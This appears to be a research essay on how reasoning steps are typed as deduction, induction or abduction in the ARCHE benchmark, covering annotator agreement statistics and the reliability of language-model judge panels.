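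The ranking can have little to do with which explanation is true. In the 1960s the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found an unexplained noise in their antenna. Mohammadian writes that New York City was the best possible source to test first, because they only had to turn the antenna towards it. Checking whether the noise came from pigeons nesting in the antenna took more work, and checking whether it came from a recent atomic test took long observation. All three explanations were wrong, and the noise was radiation left over from the Big Bang.

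The modern account, which compares rival explanations, comes from Gilbert Harman, who introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. According to *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, the main thesis of Harman's paper is that warranted induction (generalising from cases) is a special case of inference to the best explanation.

Douven's entry on abduction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of an inference that could be inductive or abductive. Someone has seen many elephants, all of them grey, and infers that all elephants are grey. The inference is inductive if they rely only on the count, and abductive if they think that all elephants being grey would best explain the count. The premises and the conclusion may be the same in both cases.

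Other philosophers treat abduction as a kind of induction, which they define as any uncertain inference that adds to knowledge. The usual logical properties don't distinguish the two. Salimi and colleagues, in *Wiring the 'Why'*, compare deduction, induction and abduction by whether new information can overturn the conclusion, whether extra premises can invalidate the inference, and whether the conclusion goes beyond the premises. Induction and abduction get the same answer on all three.

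ARCHE requires a phenomenon and some existing knowledge, which its repair request describes as leading to a hypothesis. This is closest to Peirce's account of abduction. In the wet-grass example, the phenomenon is his fact C, and the knowledge that rain wets grass corresponds to his premise "if A were true, C would be a matter of course". Unlike Peirce, ARCHE doesn't require the phenomenon to be surprising. It also doesn't include rival explanations, so it doesn't require an inference to the best explanation in Harman's sense.

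The conclusion of Peirce's formula is only that there is reason to suspect A, but a node in a graph will often assert A itself. A judge applying the modern account may reject "it rained" because a sprinkler is just as likely, while one applying Peirce's would accept it.

### Conflicting labels in AI research

AI researchers also disagree about the types, though some of the disagreement may be due to carelessness. Li and colleagues describe EntailmentBank's proof trees as deductive, but *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) lists EntailmentBank as a common benchmark for inductive reasoning.

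Peng and colleagues seem to have swapped the two labels by accident, judging by their examples. In their inductive example, sheep are afraid of wolves and Gertrude is a sheep, and the question is what Gertrude is afraid of. Answering it means applying a rule to a case, which is deduction. In their deductive example, Lily is a swan and is white, Greg is also a swan, and the question is what colour Greg is. The expected answer is white, which is an induction from one bird. EntailmentBank may have ended up under the wrong heading in the same way.

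A formal definition doesn't prevent such slips. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* defines deduction and abduction by the exact pattern of their sentences. Yet its text presents this inference as a valid deduction: everyone who had fun is smiling, certain people are smiling, so they had fun. The inference is actually abduction, and the paper also lists it correctly among its examples of abduction and gives the correct patterns in its tables.

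*An Incomplete Loop* (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024) involves a real disagreement. It studies three ways of getting a language model to do a task and matches each to a type of reasoning.

| Method | What the model receives or does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | It receives the rule, such as y = 5x + 3, and applies it | Deduction |
| Few-shot prompting | It receives some examples and answers a new case directly | Induction |
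| Instruction inference | It receives some examples, writes down a rule that fits them, and then applies the rule | Abduction |

In one test, the models saw points such as (9, 167) and (4, 67) from the hidden rule f(x) = 20x − 13. By Liu and colleagues' definitions, a model that writes down this rule is reasoning abductively. They acknowledge in a footnote that several other papers call similar processes inductive, but argue that "abductive" may suit any process in which a model evaluates hypotheses and selects one.

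*From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines induction as finding the simplest hypothesis that fits all the examples. Writing down 20x − 13 meets that definition. The paper also treats structured chain of thought as deductive, while Liu and colleagues list chain of thought under abduction, on the grounds that the model proposes one hypothesis and then relies on it.

The choice of label affects how people interpret the results. Liu and colleagues found that a model's success at proposing rules was generally unrelated to its success at learning from examples, and they report this as a gap between abduction and induction. Someone who calls both methods inductive would instead report that models can generalise without being able to state the generalisation. Only the first description suggests that models have separate faculties for Peirce's types.

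This kind of confusion may help explain why published comparisons conflict. Salimi and colleagues cite one survey that suggests abduction is the easiest of the three types for language models, and another assessment that found models often struggle with it.

### Auditing ARCHE's "better" example

Li and colleagues' "better" graph, about Cole and colleagues' light-sensitive crystal, is a good test of whether the labels work in practice. The table covers the ten of the graph's 13 conclusions that have printed text. The other three appear only as names on arrows.

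| Node | Conclusion, in brief | Label | What the step does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | We should design crystals whose optical states are fully controllable | Abduction | Goes from a need to a plan |
| I1 | New compounds of this family will probably combine complete switching with visible movement | Induction | Forecasts further cases |
| D1 | The new compounds should absorb light broadly and stay stable | Deduction | Applies a rule to a case |
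| SeriesMerit | The new series is a strong candidate | Induction | Adds up two points in its favour |
| HypSeries | Making this compound is a plausible solution | Abduction | Goes from a need to a plan |
| CrackConf | The crystal really does crack reversibly under strain | Induction | Compares a prediction with an observation |
| PhysPkg | The crystal has several optical states and heat can reset it | Induction | Joins two earlier conclusions |
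| FullFeat | The crystal has precise optical states and a mechanical response | Induction | Joins two earlier conclusions |
| Validated | The crystal's properties are firmly established | Deduction | Applies a guarantee to a list of properties |
| ROOT | We propose the crystal as a new optical actuator | Abduction | Makes a proposal |

FullFeat is the clearest mistake. One premise is that the crystal has certain optical properties, the other is that it cracks under light, and the conclusion is that it has both features. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true, and it adds nothing to them, whereas an inductive conclusion must go beyond its premises. PhysPkg has the same structure, unless the word "package" in its conclusion is meant to add something.

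The model may have mislabelled FullFeat because ARCHE requires a deduction to have a rule and a case, and FullFeat's two facts are neither. A correct label would have required adding an artificial rule such as "if the crystal cracks under light, it has both features", which is harder than calling one fact a "common pattern" and the other a "case".

A mistake like this probably doesn't lower the score. Premises that guarantee a conclusion also give it the highest possible degree of inductive support, so a judge who applies the inductive standard to FullFeat should accept it. ARCHE's accuracy figures for induction may therefore include some trivial deductions, which would make models look better at generalising than they are.

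The three abductions have a different problem. An abduction should end in a hypothesis that explains something, but all three end in a course of action. For example, the scientists' proposal to use the crystal as an actuator doesn't explain why its properties are firmly established. Philosophers call reasoning about what to do practical reasoning.

The most charitable defence uses Mohammadian's third reading, on which abduction picks out what is worth pursuing. This works fairly well for HypSeries, which suggests making a promising compound, but badly for the root, because by that point in the graph the scientists have already made and tested the crystal. The problem is probably common, since every model is prompted to end its graph with a research idea.

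The label for CrackConf can depend on whether one follows Peirce's earlier or later use of "induction". The step confirms a prediction, which Peirce called induction in his later work. In his earlier work, induction required a sample, and this step involves only one crystal. The conclusion also gives strain as the cause of the cracking, so the step is partly an explanation.

I1 is a sort of induction, but the roles of its premises look reversed. The premise labelled "induction-case" is a general claim that many kinds of crystal move under light. The premise labelled "induction-common" covers only two crystals, which switch completely but don't visibly move. A simple generalisation from those two would be that the next crystal won't move either, which is the opposite of the step's conclusion.

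D1 is an attempt at deduction, but it has a gap. Its rule covers ruthenium complexes with a particular transfer of charge, while the case, as printed, includes the fact that the new compounds contain ruthenium but omits the transfer.

By this count, six of the ten labels don't fit ARCHE's own definitions: the three abductions, the two joined facts and SeriesMerit. Another reader might accept one or two of them. Li and colleagues present the graph as an example of good structure, which it is. We can't tell from one graph how common such labels are, but this is the only example they give of a good answer.

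Some of the trouble with induction comes from ARCHE itself, which puts a common pattern among the premises but also describes induction as going from cases to a rule. If the general pattern is already a premise, there is little left to infer. The two descriptions are compatible if the premise covers only observed cases and the conclusion extends the pattern to others, as in the tadpole graph, but the prompt doesn't include this interpretation.

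### Other ways to label a step

The obvious remedy is to add types. Adding practical reasoning would give A1, HypSeries and the root a suitable label. SeriesMerit would fit what Hitchcock calls a "conductive" argument, which weighs good reasons. Analogy is another type that could be added.

Statistical inference deserves its own type because authorities disagree about how to classify it. Douven classes the inference about Louise as induction. But in another 1903 lecture, *MS 473-474 (1903)* on FromThePage, Peirce discussed a bag in which about a tenth of the berries are female. He called it induction to work out that ratio from samples, and "probable deduction" to use the established ratio to predict the next handful.

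Every new type needs its own standard of success and adds more pairs of types that an annotator could confuse. Three types make three pairs, six make 15, and ten make 45. In a benchmark of only 70 papers, the rarer types would also have too few examples for their scores to mean much.

Another option is to allow several labels per step. This would suit the grey elephants example, where the count and the explanation may both support the conclusion. But it is hard to score. If a step passes by meeting the standard for any of its labels, a model does best to put all three labels on every step. Requiring the step to meet the standard for every label would instead reward the model for giving only one.

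"Unclear" would be the right label for "the grass is wet, so it rained" when nobody has supplied the missing premise. The label would help people who annotate existing arguments more than a model that writes its own premises and can remove the ambiguity. It would also let a model avoid difficult steps. Suppose the judges accept the induction and the deduction in the tadpole graph but reject the abduction. The malformed last step also counts as wrong, so the score is 50 per cent. If the model could label those last two steps "unclear" and the scoring left them out, it would score 100 per cent. If unclear steps counted as wrong, a model would have no reason to use the label.

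Formal definitions offer the most certainty. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms* allows eight patterns of premises, of which four lead to a correct abduction, so all 216 of its problems have a definite answer. But the patterns ignore content, so "All fish are wet; this grass is wet; so this grass is a fish" matches one of the four correct ones.

Wu and colleagues' definitions are more flexible. They define the result of an abduction as

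H* = the hypothesis H with the highest p(H | O, B), among those for which B and H together entail O

where O is the observation, B is background knowledge and p is the probability that the model gives to the hypothesis. For wet grass, B says that both rain and sprinklers wet grass, so either would entail O, and the probabilities decide between them. This handles New England and Arizona very well.

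But requiring O to follow excludes many ordinary explanations. In one problem from αNLI, the dataset of paired explanations, someone walks into a maths class and ends up failing. The correct explanation is that they didn't study for the test. Not studying doesn't entail failing, unless B includes the false rule that everyone who doesn't study fails. Yet Wu and colleagues cite αNLI as a test of abduction. Their definition of induction is similarly strict, because the hypothesis has to fit every example. A single measurement error among the points would rule out 20x − 13, even if it were the true rule.

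An easier remedy is to keep the three labels and use a set procedure for assigning them. An annotator could first ask whether the premises guarantee the conclusion, and if so, label the step a deduction. If not, the annotator could ask whether the conclusion is supported by what it would explain (abduction) or by a pattern in observed cases (induction). Anything else would be "other". This would correct FullFeat, move the root to "other", and separate the three versions of the wet-grass argument.

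It would also relabel D1, because a deduction with a missing premise doesn't guarantee its conclusion. To keep failed deductions labeled as deductions, the first question would have to be whether the step has the form of a rule applied to a case. A valid step with no rule, like FullFeat, would then need an exception. Annotators could learn such conventions and might then agree well. Their agreement would show that the conventions were clear, but not that the steps had those types beforehand.

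## How well do annotators agree on a step's type?

Researchers have seldom directly measured how well annotators agree on a step's type. The closest human evidence comes from a study of designers' conversations, in which two coders agreed fairly well on whether each phrase was deductive, inductive or abductive. Some studies of models' reasoning report much higher agreement, but on labels that don't distinguish Peirce's three types. Comparing these figures requires allowing for how often annotators would agree by chance.

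### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators, Ann and Ben, label the same 100 steps. Each labels 90 of them deductions, 5 inductions and 5 abductions, but they don't always give the same step the same label.

| | Ben: deduction | Ben: induction | Ben: abduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: deduction | 84 | 3 | 3 | 90 |
| Ann: induction | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Ann: abduction | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
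| Total | 90 | 5 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on 86 steps, which sounds good. But two people who handed out labels at random in these proportions would both say "deduction" on 81 per cent of steps (0.9 × 0.9). They would match on another 0.5 per cent by both saying "induction" or both saying "abduction". Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

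κ = (0.86 − 0.815) ÷ (1 − 0.815) = 0.24

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Ann and Ben's agreement is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. All their disagreements involve a rare type, and Ben agrees with one of Ann's five inductions and one of her five abductions. If the three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be only a third, and the same 86 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.79.

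Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle and has the same scale. It also allows for more than two annotators and for missing labels.

### Typing what designers say

Cramer-Petersen, Christensen and Ahmed-Kristensen (2019), in *Empirically analysing design reasoning patterns*, recorded five teams of three professionals as they thought of ways for a hotel to use less water. They divided the transcripts into 5,792 phrases, each as short as possible while still meaningful. Of these, 2,047 belonged to one of 218 ideas, and 1,698 of those phrases contained reasoning. The final labels were 72 per cent deduction, 21 per cent abduction and 7 per cent induction.

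Cramer-Petersen and Ahmed-Kristensen tested the coding scheme themselves, so both coders already knew the theory. On 353 phrases they reached a kappa of 0.61. Most of their disagreements were about deduction, because one coder tended to find more deductions than the other in long, uninterrupted runs of phrases. After measuring this agreement, they discussed the disagreements, settled on a label for each phrase, and refined the definition before coding the remaining transcripts.

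Cramer-Petersen and colleagues call 0.61 "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, though it only just falls in that band. Landis and Koch themselves called the scale's divisions "clearly arbitrary", as Habernal and Gurevych (2016) point out in *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse*.

The figure is also a very weak measure of agreement on induction. If the sample resembled the rest of the data, only about 25 of the 353 phrases were inductive. Suppose two coders used the labels in the study's overall proportions, never labelled the same phrase inductive, and agreed on all the phrases that neither labelled inductive. They would match on 86 per cent of phrases, compared with 57 per cent by chance, and their kappa would be 0.68. A kappa above 0.61 is therefore possible with no agreement on the rarest type. Reporting agreement separately for each type would reveal this failure.

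The labels the coders agreed or disagreed on were also defined more loosely than in formal logic. In design research, an abduction can be a proposal for achieving something desirable, as well as an explanation of something observed. The coders' definition of deduction included working out the consequences of a proposal, and their definition of induction included evaluating whether something works. When one participant suggested reusing a bathroom's water, the coders labelled the suggestion an abduction and the details of how it would work deductions. When the team's facilitator extended the idea to every room in the hotel, the same participant replied, "Yes, I like that", which the coders labelled an induction. That reply doesn't generalise from observed cases, and Cramer-Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that such remarks don't have the formal role of induction. They also say that their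 deductions don't guarantee true conclusions.

Coders labelled every phrase by its wording, not by any meaning behind it. This leaves them less to disagree about, but it makes the labels depend on phrasing. The suggestion about bathroom water began with "maybe", and coders labelled it an abduction. Another participant proposed more flatly that the hotel be covered with a surface that collects dew, and coders recorded twelve deductions in a row. Cramer-Petersen and colleagues concede that an unspoken abduction may lie behind that sequence.

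They then tested whether abductions really do come early in an idea and deductions later. The pattern held when they split the ideas differently, compared the first and second halves of sessions, and looked at each team alone. They call the results "extremely reliable". But all these checks reuse the same labels, so none of them would detect a habit of labelling hedged suggestions as abductions.

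An earlier study by the same group used larger units and let coders decline to assign a type. The coders looked for a rule, a case and a result in each of 204 episodes of conversation, and classed 47 (23 per cent) as "incomplete" and one as "not classified". The later scheme had neither category, although coders could leave a phrase without a reasoning label. The high number of incomplete episodes suggests that people often don't state enough of an inference for anyone to identify its type confidently.

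Dong, Lovallo and Mounarath (2015) coded discussions in which people evaluated design ideas. Cramer-Petersen and colleagues also cite this study as evidence that coders can reliably identify deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in group conversation, but they don't repeat its agreement figures.

It is unclear how far this applies to ARCHE. Agreement on ARCHE steps could be higher, because annotators would see each step's premises and conclusion, while the design coders had short phrases that rarely contained either. It could also be lower, because most annotators wouldn't have helped write the definitions.

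### Labelling the parts of a reasoning trace

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had people label 31 reasoning traces, the long chains of thought that models write before answering. The traces all came from one model, working on mathematics, physics and chemistry questions. The annotators gave each step one of eight labels for what it does, such as planning, recalling a fact, making an assumption or reflecting on earlier work, and each connection between steps one of 14 labels, such as inferring, verifying or backtracking.

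Four of the paper's authors annotated the traces, with two working independently on each. Alpha was 0.885 for the steps and 0.919 for the connections; the second figure also covers whether two steps were connected at all. Both exceed 0.8, the level that Lee and colleagues cite as highly reliable.

Annotators disagreed most often about whether to label a step "Reasoning" or something else. In one trace, a step was that Z was a midpoint, so the midpoint formula could give the coordinates of X. One annotator labelled this as reasoning and the other as planning. Such choices also affected how they labelled the connections between steps, because carrying out a plan and following from a premise have different labels.

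The label "Reasoning" covers Peirce's three types of inference, deductive, inductive and abductive, together. If one annotator thought a step was an induction and the other an abduction, both would choose "Reasoning" and the study would record agreement. The study's high alpha is therefore not evidence that people can tell the three types apart.

Lee and colleagues combined these inferences deliberately. They considered dividing their single "infer" connection into categories from an older theory of how texts fit together, such as cause, explanation and summary, but they argue that this wouldn't change how anyone checks the reasoning. They also leave induction and deduction together at this level, because the labels on the steps can identify an induction. If several steps labelled "Example" lead to one conclusion, a reader can infer that the model is generalising. This simplification is sensible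 for studying how a trace is organised, but it would defeat the purpose of ARCHE, where a judge has to distinguish conclusions that should be certain from those that are only plausible.

In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to label the connections in reasoning traces as inference, background information, observation, reflection on the reasoning, repetition or no relation. Three annotators (one of the paper's authors, an outside participant and Anthropic's Claude Fable) then checked 95 of the model's labels, drawn from three traces.

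The author and the outsider gave the same label to 84.2 per cent of the connections, a kappa of 0.81. This is the only kappa in the check that compares two humans. The kappas ranged from 0.77, between the Llama model and the outsider, to 0.93, between the author and the majority vote, which included the author's own vote.

That is still a good result, though the sample was favourable. Banfi and colleagues used the Llama model's labels to choose similar numbers of connections from most categories, which kept chance agreement low. In a random sample where one category dominated, the same raw agreement would give a lower kappa. The annotators also saw a few practice examples with the Llama model's labels, which may have taught them to label as it did. Like ReasoningFlow, the scheme has a single category for inference, here defined as steps that follow directly from an earlier one, and no separate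 label for a generalisation or an explanatory guess.

### Everyday arguments and missing premises

Argument schemes are closer to inference types, because they too describe how premises support a conclusion. The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued dozens of these common patterns. In an argument from position to know, for example, someone well placed to know about a subject makes a claim about it, so the claim is probably true.

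Habernal and Gurevych review several attempts to apply the schemes to real texts. When Walton tried fourteen of them on political arguments, 37.1 per cent of the arguments fitted none, and he had to invent more. Another team began with five schemes and had to add two. A study of classroom discussions found the definitions ambiguous and concluded that researchers needed to have been present at the discussion to identify the schemes. Partly for these reasons, Habernal and Gurevych used a different model of argument in their own work. These are mostly problems of coverage and clarity, not measurements of agreement that could be compared with the design study's 0.61. Coverage is less of a problem for a typed graph, which has only three labels, but forcing every step into one of the three can hide poor fits.

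*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) studied enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. In one example, someone refuses a Covid vaccine because they want to have children one day. The missing premise is that the vaccine causes infertility. Annotators read tweets about Covid and immigration and decided whether each had a missing premise, a missing conclusion or neither.

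Three students helped develop the guidelines by annotating four small sets of tweets, with a discussion after each. Their agreement on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme was almost at chance level for the first set, with an alpha of 0.018. Before the second set, Pastor and Oostdijk started requiring them to write out the premises and conclusion in separate boxes, and agreement improved. Before the third, they defined more precisely which political claims counted, and alpha reached 0.454, but it fell to 0.310 on the fourth set.

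Pastor and Oostdijk attribute the fall to Annotator 1, whose work got worse in streaks, especially towards the end of a set, but their own figures don't fit this explanation very well. Annotators 1 and 3 agreed with each other on the fourth set, with a kappa of 0.746, so the low three-way figure must come largely from Annotator 2. Each set also had only 36 or 40 tweets, and different ones each time, so some of the rise and fall may just reflect which tweets were easy.

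The main annotation used the refined guidelines, a qualification test, a two-hour lesson on argumentation theory and a practice batch with feedback. Alpha on the three labels still ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches. The two batches with the highest agreement came from one group of three annotators, and the two with the lowest came from a group that shared only one member with it. This suggests that agreement can depend as much on who is annotating as on what the labels mean.

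Agreement was again lowest for the rarest label, missing conclusions, which made up 4.3 per cent of the tweets. All five votes matched on 11.1 per cent of these tweets, compared with 69.0 per cent of tweets with no enthymeme. Two of the five votes came from validators, who had seen the earlier annotations.

Pastor and Oostdijk used Walton's schemes to guide the annotators, but their alphas don't measure agreement on the schemes. Two annotators could agree that a premise was missing but disagree about what it was and how the argument worked. For example, two annotators agreed that a premise was missing from a tweet accusing officials of using false data to recommend vaccines for children, but one rebuilt the argument as a complaint about the data and the other as a claim about political control. In typed graphs, two people could likewise agree on the label "abduction" while having different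 hypotheses or evidence in mind.

### Are functions easier to agree on than types?

The highest figures do come from labels for a step's function, but the studies differ in much more than their labels.

| Study | What people labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cramer-Petersen and colleagues | Deduction, induction or abduction | κ = 0.61 |
| Cramer-Petersen and colleagues | A new idea or an aspect of an earlier one | κ = 0.71 |
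| Lee and colleagues (ReasoningFlow) | Function of a step | α = 0.885 |
| Banfi and colleagues | Relation between two steps | κ = 0.81 |
| Habernal and Gurevych | Whether an online post tries to persuade | κ = 0.59 |
| Pastor and Oostdijk | Missing premise, missing conclusion or neither | α = 0.453 |

The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, because the same two people coded the same kind of conversation. They agreed somewhat more on a phrase's role in developing an idea than on its type of inference. But the tasks used different numbers of phrases and different categories, and a gap of 0.10 could easily have other causes.

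Traces often contain phrases that mark a step's function, such as "let me double-check" for a verification or "for example" for an example. Few phrases mark an induction or an abduction as clearly, since "so" and "therefore" are used with deductive, inductive and abductive steps. This difference would make a step's function easier to recognise than its type, at least in traces.

Functions are not always easy to label, though. Habernal and Gurevych asked three annotators a yes-or-no question about the purpose of 990 comments and forum posts, and their kappa was only 0.59. Many writers never stated their position, so the annotators had to infer it from background knowledge or recognise sarcasm. Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators also had to supply unstated material, and their agreement was even lower. Agreement may therefore depend more on how much annotators have to fill in than on whether they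 are labelling functions or types. If so, people might agree quite well on the type of a step whose premises are all stated.

ARCHE's published results don't show how well annotators agree on a step's type. The human check in the main text of Li and colleagues' paper concerns the judges' verdicts on whether steps are correct. People checking a verdict start from a label the model has already chosen. They could reasonably accept the crystal graph's "induction" step, which merely joined two facts, yet call it a deduction if they labelled it from scratch. Agreement on verdicts can therefore be high even if people would disagree about types.

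A direct test wouldn't be difficult to run. Several people who didn't design the labels could independently label the type of a few hundred finished steps, seeing the premises and conclusions but not the model's labels. They could also label each step's function, so that agreement on type and agreement on function could be compared on the same steps. The sample would need enough inductions and abductions to report agreement on each.

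### What raises agreement

One reliable method is to set the step boundaries before labelling. In ReasoningFlow, one author divided every trace before the others labelled it, so its alphas don't include disagreement over the divisions, which can be considerable. Banfi and colleagues tried several ways of dividing traces by meaning and found none stable enough to use, because neighbouring sentences may be separate steps or fragments of one calculation. They settled for a program that looks for words such as "therefore" and "however". In an ARCHE graph, the model makes the divisions, so human annotators would at least start with the same steps.

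Writing out the premises helps for a similar reason, and seems to have helped with the tweets. Two people can't easily agree on the type of "the grass is wet, so it rained" if each is imagining a different missing premise. Giving them the same premise should remove much of the disagreement, but whoever writes that premise then largely determines the step's type.

A third method is to give annotators a decision tree or another fixed order of questions with a default answer. Pastor and Oostdijk gave annotators four conditions for an enthymeme, including that at least two parts of the argument be explicit. If a tweet was unclear without the surrounding conversation, annotators had to choose "none". Such a default produces agreement on the cases where annotators would otherwise differ, even when the default is wrong.

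Finally, annotators can discuss their disagreements or have someone else resolve them. This gives every step a single label and often catches slips, but it can't show that people would have reached that label separately, so researchers should measure agreement first, as Lee and colleagues did. People are also more likely to accept an answer when they are shown it first. When a person corrected a model's ReasoningFlow graphs, the corrected connections matched the model's originals with an F1 score of 0.869, where 1 is a perfect match. The best model scored only 0.646 against connections that people had drawn from scratch. The two tests used different traces, but Lee and colleagues also expect that labelling from scratch would have lowered the match.

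All four methods can raise agreement without making labels more accurate. If a guideline told annotators to call any step with "probably" in its conclusion an induction, they would agree almost perfectly. But they would all mislabel the encyclopedia's argument about a rainy month, which is a valid deduction even though it concludes only that rain is probable. Annotators can also learn the same mistaken idea of abduction from a shared lesson.

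Annotators can also disagree without any of them having made a mistake. Pastor and Oostdijk trained one classifier on majority labels and another on probabilities that reflected how the annotators had split. The second found 70.6 per cent of the enthymemes in a test set, compared with 60.8 per cent for the first. This evidence is preliminary, because the difference is only about five tweets and the training methods also differed in another way. But keeping a record of the split makes sense for inferences like the one about grey elephants, which can reasonably count as induction or abduction. If annotators split three to two on such a step and a benchmark keeps only the majority's label, it will penalise a model for an answer that two of the five annotators also gave.

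## Can language models judge typed steps reliably?

ARCHE's judges can probably tell a model whose steps are mostly sound from one whose steps are mostly unsound, but they probably can't reliably rank models that score a few points apart. Li and colleagues report that the panel's verdicts matched human labels more than 88 per cent of the time. How accurate this makes a model's score depends on how the researchers sampled the steps, how often the judges make the same mistakes, and whether the judges are lenient or strict.

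### How the votes work

Once a step has passed the format check, three language models each judge whether its conclusion follows from its premises, and the majority decides. If one judge fails to respond, the software uses the other two votes and counts a tie as correct. This makes the scoring slightly lenient, and more so the more often judges failed to respond.

The paper gives two different accounts of its panel of judges. The main text lists o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the appendix lists o3, GPT-4o and Gemini. All of these models were also being tested, so either way some judges voted on their own steps.

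Li and colleagues also describe what the judges check in two ways. In the introduction, the judges check whether a conclusion follows "given the labeled inference type", but in the appendix they check only whether it follows from the premises. The paper includes the prompts for drawing and repairing a graph, but not the one for judging it. The benchmark's code has been released, and anyone comparing new scores with the published ones should first check it for the judge panel and the judging prompt.

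The wording of the judge's instructions matters most for abductions. In ARCHE's terms, the step that led to Neptune has a phenomenon (Uranus is straying from its predicted orbit) and some knowledge (a more distant planet would pull it off course). The conclusion is that such a planet exists. A judge told that this is an abduction should check whether the planet is a good explanation, and accept the step. A judge told only to check whether the conclusion logically follows should reject it, because both premises could be true even if there were no such planet.

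The results suggest that the judges didn't apply the strict question. They accepted 87.1 per cent of Grok 3's well-formed abductions, and very few real abductions would pass a test of logical consequence. Perhaps the prompt gave the type, or the judges read "follows" loosely. They may also have learned the type from the conclusion. In the "better" graph, all ten printed conclusions begin with "Abduction", "Induction" or "Deduction". The software presumably shows the judges the model's own wording, because these conclusions have no source text to fetch.

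### What the 88 per cent figure measures

To validate the panel, Li and colleagues sampled steps evenly from the three types of inference. They also divided the sample by whether the panel had judged the step correct or incorrect, and whether its vote was unanimous. People then labelled the steps independently, and the panel agreed with their labels more often than any single judge did.

A balanced sample includes enough of the rarer cases to study, but the panel's overall accuracy on that sample isn't its accuracy on ordinary steps. If the four kinds of vote are equally common in the sample, half the votes are split two to one, and these probably involve harder steps. If the panel were right on 96 per cent of unanimous votes and 80 per cent of split votes, its overall accuracy would fall as split votes became more common.

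| Share of votes that are split | Panel's accuracy | Average judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.8% | 88.8% |
| 50% (balanced sample) | 88.0% | 78.0% |
| 80% | 83.2% | 67.2% |

The last column shows that a balanced sample can also exaggerate the benefit of voting. When the vote is unanimous, each judge is as accurate as the panel. When it is split, one judge disagrees with the majority, so if the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, the average judge is right only 60 per cent. In this example, the panel leads by 10 points in the balanced sample, but by only 4 points if a fifth of ordinary votes are split.

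Weighting each kind of vote by how often it occurs in the full results would fix this. Li and colleagues must have these counts, because their software recorded a verdict for every step. Their description of the check also omits the number of steps, the number of annotators and any measure of the annotators' agreement, such as kappa. With 120 steps, for instance, a figure of 88 per cent would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

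### Do three judges give three opinions?

Voting helps most when judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right on 80 per cent of steps and err independently, all three are right on 51.2 per cent of steps (0.8³) and exactly two are right on another 38.4 per cent (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right on 89.6 per cent. If the judges always err together, the majority is right on only 80 per cent, the same as a single judge.

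In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured where real judges fall between these extremes. The study is unusually relevant to ARCHE because most of its items are single inference steps. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In αNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

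Kohli summarised the overlap in errors as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. On MNLI r was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Panels of three were equivalent to 1.7 on average. The trio most like ARCHE's judges was GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose pairwise correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.60. By the same formula, those three are equivalent to about 1.4 votes.

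| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| αNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

Even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected from independent judges. Asking them to reason step by step before answering slightly raised the correlation, to 0.456, and slightly lowered the panel's accuracy, to 69.2 per cent.

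Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. On the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35 per cent of people had given the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was 0.44 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the right answers are fixed in advance.

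Other studies found similar overlap on very different tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Forecasting probably overstates the problem for judges, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, the paper puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3.

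More accurate judges may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared as many as 349 models on one set of benchmarks and found that more accurate models made more similar errors. A panel of newer models would probably be more accurate than ARCHE's, but its members might also agree more often when wrong. Shared errors would do more harm if the judges' verdicts also guided repairs to the graphs, as they do in the PEARL project of Su and colleagues.

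### Do judges favour their own steps?

ARCHE's results show no sign of strong favouritism. o3 is on both versions of the panel, yet the judges accepted only 40.0 per cent of its well-formed deductions and 42.2 per cent of its inductions, among the lowest rates of any model. Grok 3, whose developer had no model on the panel, had the highest acceptance rate for all three types of well-formed step. There could still be a small bias, since other judges might have accepted even fewer of o3's steps.

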